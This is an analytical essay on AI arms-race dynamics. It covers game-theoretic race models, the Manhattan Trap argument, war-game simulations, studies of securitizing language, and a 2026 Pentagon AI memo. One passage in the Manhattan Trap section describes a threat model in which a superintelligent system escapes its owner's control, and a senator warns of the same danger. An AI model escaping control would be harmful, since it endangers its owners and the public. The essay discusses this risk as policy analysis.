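Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A laboratory may, for example, know its budget but not how hard the problem is. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth its safety level, *s*, times the enmity between teams, *e*. But with *n* teams, the cut also makes disaster more likely in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety. More rivals or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A higher μ means more safety,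 because skill then decides the race and cutting safety gains little.

If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, with the same cap, so a leader with a rival close behind takes hardly any precautions.

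The following probabilities of disaster come from putting μ = 2 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams don't know anyone's position, including their own, because a team then can't tell whether a small cut in safety would win the race or be wasted. Knowing everyone's position is usually more dangerous than knowing only one's own, though the order can reverse when μ and enmity are both low.

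The model assumes that the highest score always wins, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that no team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. It also leaves out the option of not building the AI, so it can't explain why a race begins, but it does suggest how the arms-race narrative could make one worse. Someone who says that a Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe is setting enmity at 1, and if they add that China is only months behind, they are telling the leader that its lead is small.

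*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the best score always wins. It adds a measure of *decisiveness*, which is how much a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners gains little, so states take more care. Public knowledge of capabilities then becomes safer than private knowledge, because states that discover a wide gap compete less. The warning in *Racing to the Precipice* about open information therefore applies mainly to races that a slight lead can decide. That warning depends on the same disputed premise as Aschenbrenner's case for racing, that a lead of a few months could decide the outcome.

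### The missile gap

The Cold War provides some evidence that a mistaken belief can help produce a real arms build-up. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it learned its estimates were wrong, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

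Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet leadership hoped to discourage the Americans by appearing unbeatable. The bluff had the opposite effect because the Americans couldn't see the real numbers. Similarly, the United States had developed the atomic bomb partly because it feared a German one. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to support it had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

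These cases only partly support the self-fulfilling argument. Khrushchev's boasts encouraged the false belief about missiles, so the Americans who spread it weren't solely responsible. The build-up also continued after the mistake was discovered, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles. Perhaps it had other reasons to build them, or perhaps a large weapons programme is hard to stop once begun. If the second explanation is right, correcting a false story about China would do more good before a race than during one.

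### When the laggard catches up

Many American policies, such as controls on chip exports, aim to keep China behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), examines whether a wider gap between rivals is safer. In their model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology, at speeds that depend partly on luck. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win the contest but more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides.

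If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning with what it knows, the laggard waits. Helping it catch up then raises the risk, because it becomes able to compete. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on technology it barely understands. In that case, catching up lowers the risk, because the laggard can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a running race. Runners who are far behind give up, and those who are level have too much to lose by cheating, but those slightly behind may see cutting a corner as their only chance.

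Hatz credits the paper with showing the particular dangers of closely matched competitors, which is only half of what it found. The paper also differs from *Racing to the Precipice*, in which the most dangerous contest is a close one between teams that know each other's strength, largely because its model lets states wait. Teams in the older model choose only once, so a close rival is simply a reason to cut safety, whereas a state in the newer model that has drawn level can hope to win later with something safer.

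Safety research can also increase the risk of disaster. In one of the paper's examples, where enmity is fairly low, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Above about 20 percent, they wait until they have fully mastered the technology before deploying that version. Research that cut the danger of each attempt from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely, because both states would stop waiting.

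These results assume that each side can see what the other knows, that research proceeds at a fixed pace and that a disaster is worse than losing. The main version also assumes that a state can eventually make the technology completely safe, though the results are largely similar without this assumption. Stafford and colleagues also focus on the safest equilibrium, so real states might end up in a less safe one.

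On most estimates, Chinese models are several months behind American ones, which may well be close enough to tempt a developer to cut corners on safety. An export control that keeps a hostile and capable rival just short of the lead might therefore be riskier than one that puts it out of contention, or than no control at all. Stafford and colleagues are wary of recommending that anyone widen or narrow a gap based on their model, and think it may be better to reduce enmity. In their model, more enmity never lowers the risk, whereas most other factors can raise or lower it. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analyse another option, a bargain in which the leader shares some of its knowledge and the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. When the rewards of being first are high, the bargain works only for some sizes of gap.

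### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premises of people who want to race to superintelligence and argue that these make the race self-defeating. One premise is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments understand this and put their survival first. From these premises they derive three dangers:

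- **War.** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has good reason to attack the project while it still can, perhaps with a limited strike on data centres or chip factories. If the project's security is poor, the rival can steal the models and keep up. If security is excellent, theft won't work and an attack becomes more attractive.
- **Loss of control.** A system that can defeat the armed forces of great powers would also be a mortal danger to its owner if it escaped control. A decisive advantage also probably requires a very sudden jump in ability, which leaves little time to work out how to control the system.
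- **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreigners. A race to protect liberal democracy could end in a coup.

A rival that expected to win the race might not attack. But the race would then be close, and the leader would have no spare time for safety.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma. In their illustrative table, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing 1. The table describes a trust dilemma only if the lone racer gets 2 and the state left behind gets 0. On that reading, restraint is the better choice whenever the rival's chance of restraint is at least one in nine, so even poor inspections could be enough. This threshold is much lower than the two-thirds in the earlier example, mainly because Katzke and Futerman value mutual restraint so highly.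 Anyone who thinks that war is unlikely and superintelligence easy to control would choose different numbers and could conclude that states face a prisoner's dilemma after all.

A reader who is sure that China will race regardless can accept nearly all of this and still want to race, because racing is the better choice in any trust dilemma when the rival is certain to race. In Katzke and Futerman's table, racing then scores 1 and holding back scores 0. They also describe a case in which they expect a government to race. In that case, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. It also believes that holding back carries a 20 percent risk that China will build it, which it considers equally bad, so racing is the smaller risk.

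That example leaves out war, the first danger on their own list. If racing also carries an independent 15 percent chance of starting a catastrophic war, its total risk rises to 23.5 percent, and holding back becomes the better choice. The example also assumes that the United States would finish first, and that China's 20 percent wouldn't fall if the United States held back. This last assumption, hidden in the word "regardless," contradicts the self-fulfilling argument.

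If China were certain to build superintelligence, though, the 20 percent would become 100 and the case for racing would be very strong. The main way to resist that case would be to deny that defeat is as bad as extinction, as the physicist Arthur Compton did when he said it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. *The Manhattan Trap* therefore doesn't refute a reader who is certain about China, but it shows how much that reader's case depends on certainty. The public evidence about China's aims falls well short of justifying that certainty.

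The paper is less convincing when it says that outsiders could easily tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work, because AI companies already use commercial coding agents in their own research. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that their argument doesn't apply to someone who wants a general lead in military or commercial AI.

### Playing out the race

Simulation games let people act out a race instead of calculating one. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, which three of the researchers ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn represents about two years, and in it a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects. Teams can keep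 their policy actions and research allocations secret. A facilitator then works out what happens, often by rolling dice. The game ends when someone builds an AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

When research was public, the companies almost always raced. Teams usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly, and when they did, somebody usually cheated. In almost every game, the facilitators explicitly offered teams the option of delaying deployment. No team ever did so because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players came from backgrounds concerned with AI safety. Games tended to end better when states coordinated or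 players paused development earlier.

The designers built the race into the rules, so the 43 games shouldn't be treated as 43 observations of how a race would go. Teams had victory conditions, and the facilitator secretly asked each party to an agreement whether it wanted to defect. The three facilitators had also helped to design the game, and they wrote the paper largely from memory, having filled in records for only 17 games. Players were mostly young, educated and from Europe or North America, so the China team's decisions usually reflected a Westerner's idea of China, though its players tended to take safety at least as seriously as the American team did. Losing also had no consequences for the players, which may have made them more reckless than real leaders would be.

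Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and describe the game as mainly educational. Others have relied on it more heavily. *The Manhattan Trap* cites it as a game in which runners-up "regularly" enter direct military conflict, but the facilitators' example of such an attack is a cyber operation. The games are useful for finding possibilities that a planner might miss, such as a theft in the final turn that undoes years of careful work, but they can't show how likely any of these events is.

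Like Zhang and Dafoe's survey, the games had no comparison group that started without the idea of a race, so they can't show whether talk of a race causes one. A better test would have many groups play the same game, with only half told beforehand that the other side was already racing.

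## What defence bodies say about AI

Arms-race narratives and the outlook of defence bodies are the two proposed causes of the threat framing. If armed forces and defence ministries push governments towards that framing, their documents should describe AI differently from those of civilian agencies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to measure the difference by counting how often American texts use the language of war and the language of regulation. They found a large contrast, but in texts from the White House, an advisory commission and legislative researchers, not the Pentagon.

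### Twenty-five texts and thirty codes

Their collection has three parts: official documents, statements by scientists and other experts, and articles from CNN and *The New York Times*. For the official documents, they searched the websites of executive departments for texts that explicitly dealt with AI and national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They then used a program called Atlas.ti to attach labels, or codes, to passages. They took the first codes from securitization theory and added more after a first reading of the texts, for a total of thirty.

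Explicit language about threats and urgent calls to action were treated as signs that a text framed AI as a threat. Signs of the risk framing included discussion of the underlying causes of harm, everyday dangers and conventional regulation. Two of the 25 texts fitted neither framing, including a 2024 State Department statement that mentioned no enemy, no military use and nothing in need of protection.

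Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mainly compare a report by the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), which Eric Schmidt chaired, with President Biden's 2023 executive order. They also give some figures for a 2020 Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security. Each percentage in the table is a code's share of all the codings in that document.

| Document | Militarization | Regulation | Adversary |
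|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | 1.60% | 20.32% | Not reported |
| NSCAI report | 10.67% | 3.34% | 5.5% |
| Congressional Research Service report | 43.7% | Not reported | 6.21% |

The commission's share of military codings is nearly seven times the executive order's, and its share of regulatory codings is about a sixth of the order's. The most common code in the executive order is "risk", at 42.24 percent.

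Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also counted how often codes occurred together across the whole collection. "Adversary" occurred with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. "Regulation" occurred with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" only 7 times. These figures fit their argument well, but the link between military language and threats is weaker. "Militarization" occurred with "risk" 27 times and with "threat" 11 times, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1. "Risk" is about three times as common as "threat" in the whole collection, so "threat" was only slightly more common relative to "risk" in military passages than one would expect by chance.

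### What the percentages measure

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that national security and defence bodies take a more openly threat-based position, in line with their missions. Their best evidence comes from two non-military bodies: the NSCAI, which was a temporary advisory commission, and the Research Service, which has no forces to equip or budget to defend. None of the government texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells name comes from the Pentagon.

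A document's vocabulary also depends on its subject, so a report on military AI will use military words whoever writes it. The "adversary" code is a better sign of the threat framing, because a writer can describe military technology without dwelling on an enemy. The Research Service's share of military codings is four times the commission's, but its share of "adversary" codings is only 0.7 percentage points higher. Most of the extra military language therefore seems to reflect the topic. A fairer test would compare what the Pentagon and a civilian agency wrote about the same use of AI, such as defending computer networks.

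Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that the president in office may also explain some of the contrast. By the dates they give, the two threat-based reports appeared during Donald Trump's first term, and the risk-based order was Biden's. But party alone can't explain the language, because Trump's own orders varied. His 2019 executive order on AI has a section on protecting America's technological advantage, while his 2020 order on trustworthy AI in federal agencies mostly treats security as a matter of indirect consequences.

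They report no check on whether a second person would have coded the passages the same way. The omission matters more for "militarization" than for a word like "regulation", because coding it requires more judgement.

### Counting mentions of China

As further evidence that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) framed AI as a threat, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say that its report refers to China 696 times. They cite the commission's *Interim Report* (2019), but the number seems too high for that document. The word "China" appears about 42 times in the first 36 pages, even though they include a section on the country, and adding "Chinese" brings the total to about 60. The report has 96 pages, so the other 60, which include 27 pages of references, would have to mention China about 11 times each to reach 696.

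The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final report* (2021) is a likelier source, because it has 751 pages and would need slightly less than one mention per page. If the researchers counted words in the final report, they may have coded it too, and the 10.67 percent would then describe a different document from the one they cite. That would also complicate the explanation based on the president in office, since the final report came out after Biden replaced Trump.

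In the interim report, the commissioners call China "our most serious strategic competitor" and say that AI will be at the centre of the competition. But their list of dangers also includes accidents, the loss of privacy and the spread of AI to criminals, and they point out that a system without safeguards can do harm whoever uses it. They made international cooperation one of their five lines of work and rejected a simple choice between cooperating with China and cutting ties. Much of the report is about threats and much of it is about risks, so neither label describes all of it.

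### Safety in three capitals

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official language in the United States, the European Union and China. They collected policy texts from 2023 to 2025 and recorded which terms appeared within 15 words of each other. They then calculated whether each pair occurred together more often than chance would predict. If *P*(*x*) and *P*(*y*) are the shares of passages that contain each term, and *P*(*x*,*y*) is the share that contain both, the score is

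log₂[*P*(*x*,*y*) / (*P*(*x*)*P*(*y*))] ÷ −log₂ *P*(*x*,*y*)

A score of 0 means that the terms occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that they always occur together. Suppose two terms each appear in 10 percent of passages. They would appear together in 1 percent of passages by chance, which gives a score of 0. If they appeared together in 5 percent, the score would be about 0.54.

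The term closest to "safety" in the European texts was "health", with a score of 0.517. In the American texts it was "robustness" (0.383), followed by "reliability" (0.342). The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and its closest term was "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang infer that European officials treat AI as a product to certify, American officials as a system to make more reliable, and Chinese officials as infrastructure that must support social order.

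In this comparison, American officials appear the least concerned with threats, which is almost the opposite of what someone who had read only the NSCAI's work would expect. "Threat" appears in the European and Chinese lists of the 20 terms closest to "safety" or *anquan*, but not in the American list. Neither "adversary" nor "military" is among the 49 American terms that Guo and Zhang list as most important.

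The choice of texts probably explains this. Guo and Zhang name documents about civil governance, such as the EU's AI Act and Biden's executive order, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells had already classed as risk-based. So the two studies agree about American civil policy partly because both cover the same order. The American collection also looks small. "Safety" occurs only 26 times in it, and "finance", one of its most influential terms, 6 times.

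Guo and Zhang go further and argue that governments which define AI so differently can't be competing over a single asset. Texts on civil regulation can't support that claim, because two countries could regulate chatbots quite differently while their armed forces wanted the same drones.

### The Pentagon's memo

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, issued its AI strategy on January 9 as a six-page memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to senior officials and commanders. A classified annex went out separately.

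Hegseth calls the military's adoption of AI a race five times, once using the phrase "AI arms race" in a paragraph about designing systems so that engineers can swap their parts quickly. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, observes that Hegseth never argues that a race exists and treats it as a settled condition for decisions about what to buy. This reading is fair, because Hegseth writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and concludes that "speed wins", but presents no evidence about how fast anyone else is moving.

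The unclassified memo doesn't name any rival country. Hegseth refers to "our adversaries" and "the enemy", and attributes the pace of the race to commercial innovation in the United States. The words "threat" and "safety" don't appear. A researcher who measured securitization by counting references to China would score this memo at zero, although it is much more forceful than the NSCAI's interim report.

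Its force comes from the instructions:

- Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for future purchases.
- Any office that refuses a data request from the Pentagon's central AI office must justify the refusal to a more senior official within seven days.
- Users must give a first demonstration of each of seven "pace-setting projects" within six months. One project will develop AI agents for battle management, up to and including the steps that lead to a strike. Another is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
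- Officials will review the funding of military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.

Hegseth tells officials to judge trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war". The board can't set aside laws passed by Congress, but it can waive the department's own policies, which govern much of military testing, security approvals and data sharing. Hegseth also mentions testing and certification in his passage about removing "blockers", which could mean removing obstacles to testing or removing tests that are themselves obstacles. An official in a hurry could easily read it the second way.

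Some of this impatience is understandable. In 2019, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence described how a military AI application might take two weeks to develop, but more than six months to get permission to use the necessary data and another six months to a year to get permission to run on an existing network. The commission blamed a "peacetime mentality and risk-averse culture". It also wanted faster adoption, but recommended investing in ways to find and fix a system's weaknesses so that the military could use it sooner. Hegseth repeated its complaint about peacetime habits but left out most of its advice about testing.

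The memo only partly matches the Copenhagen School's model of securitization. It contains urgency, an enemy and exceptional procedures, but Hegseth doesn't claim that the nation's survival is at stake. His stated aim, "Military AI Dominance", goes well beyond survival. He also didn't have to persuade an audience, because the memo was an order to his subordinates. The memo better fits Didier Bigo's account, in which security professionals turn an issue into a security matter through their daily work. After enough monthly progress reports ranked by speed, officials may treat AI as a race whether or not they believe the arms-race narrative.

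Nearly everything in the memo serves the United States or its forces. Allies appear as a source of access, capabilities and investment. "Human flourishing" appears once, when Hegseth quotes a Trump executive order that lists it among the purposes of American dominance.

### Two meanings of "imperfect alignment"

Hegseth, the defence secretary, writes in the memo that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use *alignment* to mean getting a system to pursue the goals that people intend. Hegseth may have meant something less alarming, but if he used the word in this sense, he was telling commanders to accept AI that might not do what they want, in an organization that plans to use it in choosing targets.

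Managers also use "alignment" for agreement among offices, plans and policies. On this reading, Hegseth meant that units shouldn't wait until every part of the department agrees. The rest of the memo partly supports this reading. He uses forms of the word twice more, to say that the strategy is aligned with the White House's AI Action Plan and to require that existing guidance align with the memo. The sentence is also in a paragraph about how quickly the organization learns and adopts new systems.

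The managerial meaning seems somewhat more likely, but an AI strategy is an odd place to use the word without explaining it, and the people who carry out the order may read it either way. Both readings put speed first, at the risk of either some untidy administration or weapons that behave unpredictably. Critics who quote the sentence as proof that the Pentagon has knowingly accepted misaligned AI claim more than the text supports.

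### Other defence ministries

Two of Hegseth's seven projects resemble Chinese military plans. In 2019 the NSCAI reported that Chinese researchers were working on drone swarms and on AI to support commanders' decisions. But this is an American account, and it describes what the Chinese military wants to build more than how it talks about the risks.

The British defence ministry's AI strategy, published in June 2022, offers a better comparison of language. It also calls for adopting AI "at pace and scale" to gain a military advantage, but another of its four main objectives is to shape AI's development around the world in ways that promote security, stability and democratic values. The ministry published a policy on safe and responsible use alongside it. British officials were still writing about Britain's interests, the strategy predates ChatGPT, and public strategies are naturally worded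 more politely than internal orders. Even so, the strategy suggests that a defence ministry can want AI quickly without treating caution as an obstacle, and that not all such organizations write in the tone of Hegseth's memo.

### The call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that developers must slow the pace at which they improve AI models, a position that conflicted directly with the memo. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon backed the idea. According to NDTV Profit's *Trump Advisers Meet With Anthropic Executive Over AI Safety*, Trump dismissed fears about the risks as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

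Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, acknowledged on September 23 that any technology carries risks but said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", MeriTalk reports. He spoke a few hours before Xi Jinping was due to arrive in the United States for talks with Trump.

The phrase equates AI models with weapons and assumes that the United States would be slowing down alone. It is a partly valid objection to a slowdown by American companies only, but it doesn't apply to the pause that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate for both countries. Stanley also said that American technology companies were ahead and would stay ahead. If he is right about that, a short delay would set the United States back less than the comparison with disarmament implies.

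Air Force Secretary Troy Meink also described AI as a race. Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, a Hungarian report that draws on *Politico*, reports that he said that, for military and economic reasons, the country must not lose it. Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that an AI system that escaped control could harm the Pentagon as easily as any other organization. In his view, the department is good at assessing risks but had so far avoided assessing this one.

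The position of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is harder to classify. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026) reports that on September 10, two days before Amodei's essay, he responded in a speech to a former Anthropic engineer's warning that AI might kill everyone. Michael spoke of a "doom loop" of fears and said the free market, cooperation within the industry and contact with the government could limit the harm.

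Six days later, with the slowdown debate under way, he opposed government ownership of AI companies and rules that would apply before a product's release. He preferred to enforce existing laws when something went wrong, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. He also suggested that companies could voluntarily pause some of their work while they studied the risks. Little of this was specific to defence, and in the coding study's terms it is closer to normal politics than to a threat.

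According to Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, Michael in June called the weaponization of AI models concerning and said that their developers had a duty to protect them from misuse. Yet he helped lead the negotiations that ended with the Pentagon declaring Anthropic a threat to its supply chain, after the company asked for limits on military uses of its models. His framing thus changed within a few months, depending on the question. He wanted few rules for AI companies and few restrictions from them on what the Pentagon could do.

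The Pentagon's influence can't be separated from the president's in the September replies, because Stanley was agreeing with Trump in public. An episode from May 2023 is a somewhat better test, because the department's chief information officer, John Sherman, was then working for Biden. *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (Demarest, 2023) reports that Sherman answered calls for a six-month pause with "No". The risk-based executive order that Biden signed five months later didn't impose a pause either, so the Pentagon and the White House may have differed more in emphasis than in policy. Still, the refusal to slow down evidently began before Trump's return to office, whereas the order to weigh risks as if the country were at war came from Hegseth.

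## Why defence organizations put the nation first

John Sherman in 2023 and Cameron Stanley in 2026 worked for presidents who disagreed about AI, but both rejected calls to slow down. Their jobs may partly explain why. Graham Allison made the best-known argument that officials' positions shape their views in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a book about the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that a government consists of organizations that follow their own routines and officials who bargain with one another, so it rarely acts like one person choosing a policy. Those officials tend to see each problem from the perspective of their own jobs.

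Allison's evidence came mainly from the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and his general idea predicts little more than that a defence secretary will care about defence. It doesn't explain why a defence secretary would worry more about a foreign rival than about an unreliable AI system, when either could hurt the country. Possible reasons include the law, worst-case planning, budgets and careers, secrecy, and dependence on contractors.

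### One country's law and one country's enemies

A defence ministry has a legal mandate to defend one state, whose legislature funds it and whose government can dismiss its leaders. An official who wanted to delay a weapon because it might endanger foreigners would have to look for a legal reason, whereas danger to the country's own troops is reason enough. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) reports that the Pentagon based even its 2020 ethical principles for AI partly on national law, using the US Constitution and Title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces, as well as the law of war.

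Defence organizations' mandate isn't purely national, because the law of war also protects civilians on the enemy's side. The mandate changes much more slowly than policy. It can explain whose safety comes first, but not how much risk officials will take, because rushing an AI system could also endanger the nation by killing American soldiers or starting a war that nobody in Washington wanted.

More specifically, defence organizations are prone to alarm because they plan for the worst case. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington described officers as judging other countries by what they can do rather than what they intend. This makes sense, since intentions can change quickly. Planners who wrongly assume that a rival is friendly may also lose a war, whereas the opposite mistake only wastes money. Estimates of a rival's strength therefore tend to rise, as the US Air Force's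 did during the missile gap. AI probably makes this worse, because satellites can't measure a model's abilities the way they can eventually count missiles.

Worst-case planning can't explain why officials apply it to the rival and not to their own machines. A consistent planner would also assume that the American system might fail at the worst possible moment. Looking only at capabilities can also be reassuring, since a planner who ignored China's intentions and counted its advanced chips might not worry much.

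### The generals of 1914

The best evidence that armed forces can develop a shared bias comes from the years before the First World War. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large and growing advantage. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) shows that Europe's armies still came to believe that attackers would win quickly.

The French general Ferdinand Foch wrongly concluded that better guns must help the attacker. He imagined two thousand men attacking one thousand. If every man fired once a minute, the attackers would fire a thousand more bullets a minute than the defenders. If every man fired ten times a minute, they would fire ten thousand more. Foch overlooked that the ratio stays at two to one however fast the guns fire, and that the attackers are exposed as they run across open ground.

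Jack Snyder, who studied French, German and Russian war plans from this period, found part of the explanation in the armies' own interests. An army that plans to attack can ask for more money, enjoys more prestige and has a better argument for keeping civilians out of its planning. Barry Posen examined France, Britain and Germany between the world wars in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984). He agreed that armed forces usually prefer to attack, but found that civilian leaders tend to overrule them when danger from abroad increases. In the 1930s, for example, British ministers insisted on fighter defences that the Royal Air Force, which favoured bombers, had neglected. Posen thought the balance of power explained military doctrine slightly better than the habits of military organizations did.

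Hegseth's conviction that "speed wins" somewhat resembles Foch's thinking, since both men treat one quality as the key to victory and pay less attention to how it could go wrong. But Snyder, Posen and Van Evera were writing about European armies, not software. AI is also hard to classify as offensive or defensive, because the same model can find a flaw for an attacker to exploit or a defender to repair. Critics had already raised this kind of objection about ordinary weapons. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly reports their complaints that such classifications are subjective and that the theory relies too heavily on the First World War.

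Van Evera's evidence also weakens a purely military explanation, because civilians shared the officers' belief. France's president said that only the offensive suited the temperament of French soldiers, and Germany's chancellor expected a war like a "brief storm". German officers had helped spread the idea among the public, so the army may still have been its main source. But by 1914, putting civilians in charge would not have been enough to correct the mistake.

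### Budgets, careers and a useful rival

Defence organizations have to explain what they need money for. A rival with a known number of ships and drones is easier to plan against, and to describe to Congress, than an accident whose probability nobody can estimate. People also usually build their careers by running programmes rather than cancelling them.

A dispute over the Pentagon's central AI office shows how a foreign rival can be useful in arguments about bureaucracy. In August 2025 the department moved the office out of its senior leadership and into its research branch. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) argued that adoption would decide whether the American or the Chinese military "wins the current AI race", and that demoting the office would slow adoption. Radha Plumb had run the office, and Michael Horowitz, the political scientist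 who wrote about aircraft carriers, had been a deputy assistant secretary. Pentagon officials defended the move as a step towards an "AI-first push". Both sides thus appealed to faster adoption. Plumb and Horowitz no longer had budgets to protect, so they may have believed what they wrote, or known from experience which arguments work in the Pentagon.

Yet the incentives don't always depend on an enemy. Hegseth gave a speech at SpaceX's headquarters in January 2026, the month of his AI strategy memo. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth promised "AI deployment velocity metrics" within 30 days as new benchmarks for programmes across the department. These would give officers a reason to hurry even if China gave up AI.

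Military careers can also give people a reason to resist AI, as the fate of the X-47B drone suggests. GovAI's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military* describes political leaders pressing for rapid adoption while obstacles persist inside the armed forces. Hegseth's need for a board to remove barriers indicates that budgets and careers do not always favour a race.

### Secrets and suppliers

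Secrecy can hide dangers that rivals share. Suppose two armies each discover that their target-recognition software mistakes ambulances for missile launchers in heavy rain. Both would be safer if each knew about the other's problem, but an army that admits a flaw also tells its enemy how to exploit it. Both armies therefore keep the flaw secret, and civilian officials who might have pressed for a common solution never learn of it. Van Evera argues that states become more secretive when they think attackers have the advantage, because losing the contest for information then harms their security more directly.

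The evidence that this happens with military AI is mostly indirect. Hegseth complained in his SpaceX speech that the military keeps much of its data in separate databases that its own operators and engineers can't see. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, says that if the Air Force certified an AI system that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers wouldn't even have to read the Air Force's evidence. The cause in this case is a lack of common standards more than secrecy, but if one country's forces share safety knowledge so poorly with each other, it is unlikely to reach a rival's forces.

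Secrecy hides careful work as well as reckless work, so outsiders can't tell whether an armed force is being reckless. It mainly makes it harder for others to point out what officials have missed, rather than giving officials a reason to put the nation first.

Dependence on contractors brings the companies' own account of the AI race into the Pentagon. The department buys the most capable models instead of building them, so its officials have to stay on good terms with the sellers. At SpaceX, Hegseth announced that Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, would join Google's Gemini on the department's AI website. He spoke of tapping "hundreds of billions of dollars in private capital" and introduced his new AI chief, Stanley, who had recently worked in the private sector.

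Suppliers don't all press for the same policies, however. *Beyond Killer Robots* notes that governments and technology companies have quarrelled in public over the terms of military access to advanced AI. Anthropic wanted limits on how the Pentagon used its models, so a Pentagon that took its views from its suppliers might have become more cautious. Hegseth instead said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". On this issue the Pentagon was trying to change its supplier's position, which suggests that contractors support the Pentagon's outlook more than they create it.

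### Outside the civilian rules

European law largely separates military AI from civilian AI. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers private companies as well as armies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act but kept this exemption, as shown in the updated wording of *Article 2 Scope*.

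The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI* explains that systems with both military and civilian uses remain within the Act. A company that sells the same software to an army and a hospital must therefore still follow the rules for the hospital sale. Verfassungsblog warns that in practice it is hard to separate national security, which the Act excludes, from ordinary public security, which it covers.

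EU legislators gave two reasons for excluding military uses from the AI Act, neither of which depends on an AI race. *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) cites the EU treaty, which leaves national security to member states, and the role of public international law in governing defence policy.

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization separate from the EU, set a similar limit in its convention on AI. Article 3(4) reads: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." For national security more broadly, governments may choose not to apply the convention, but they must still obey international law and respect their democratic institutions.

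In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) says that the drafters took the language of the defence clause from the organization's 1949 founding statute. The clause therefore reflects a division of labour that predates the term "artificial intelligence", rather than a victory for the arms-race narrative.

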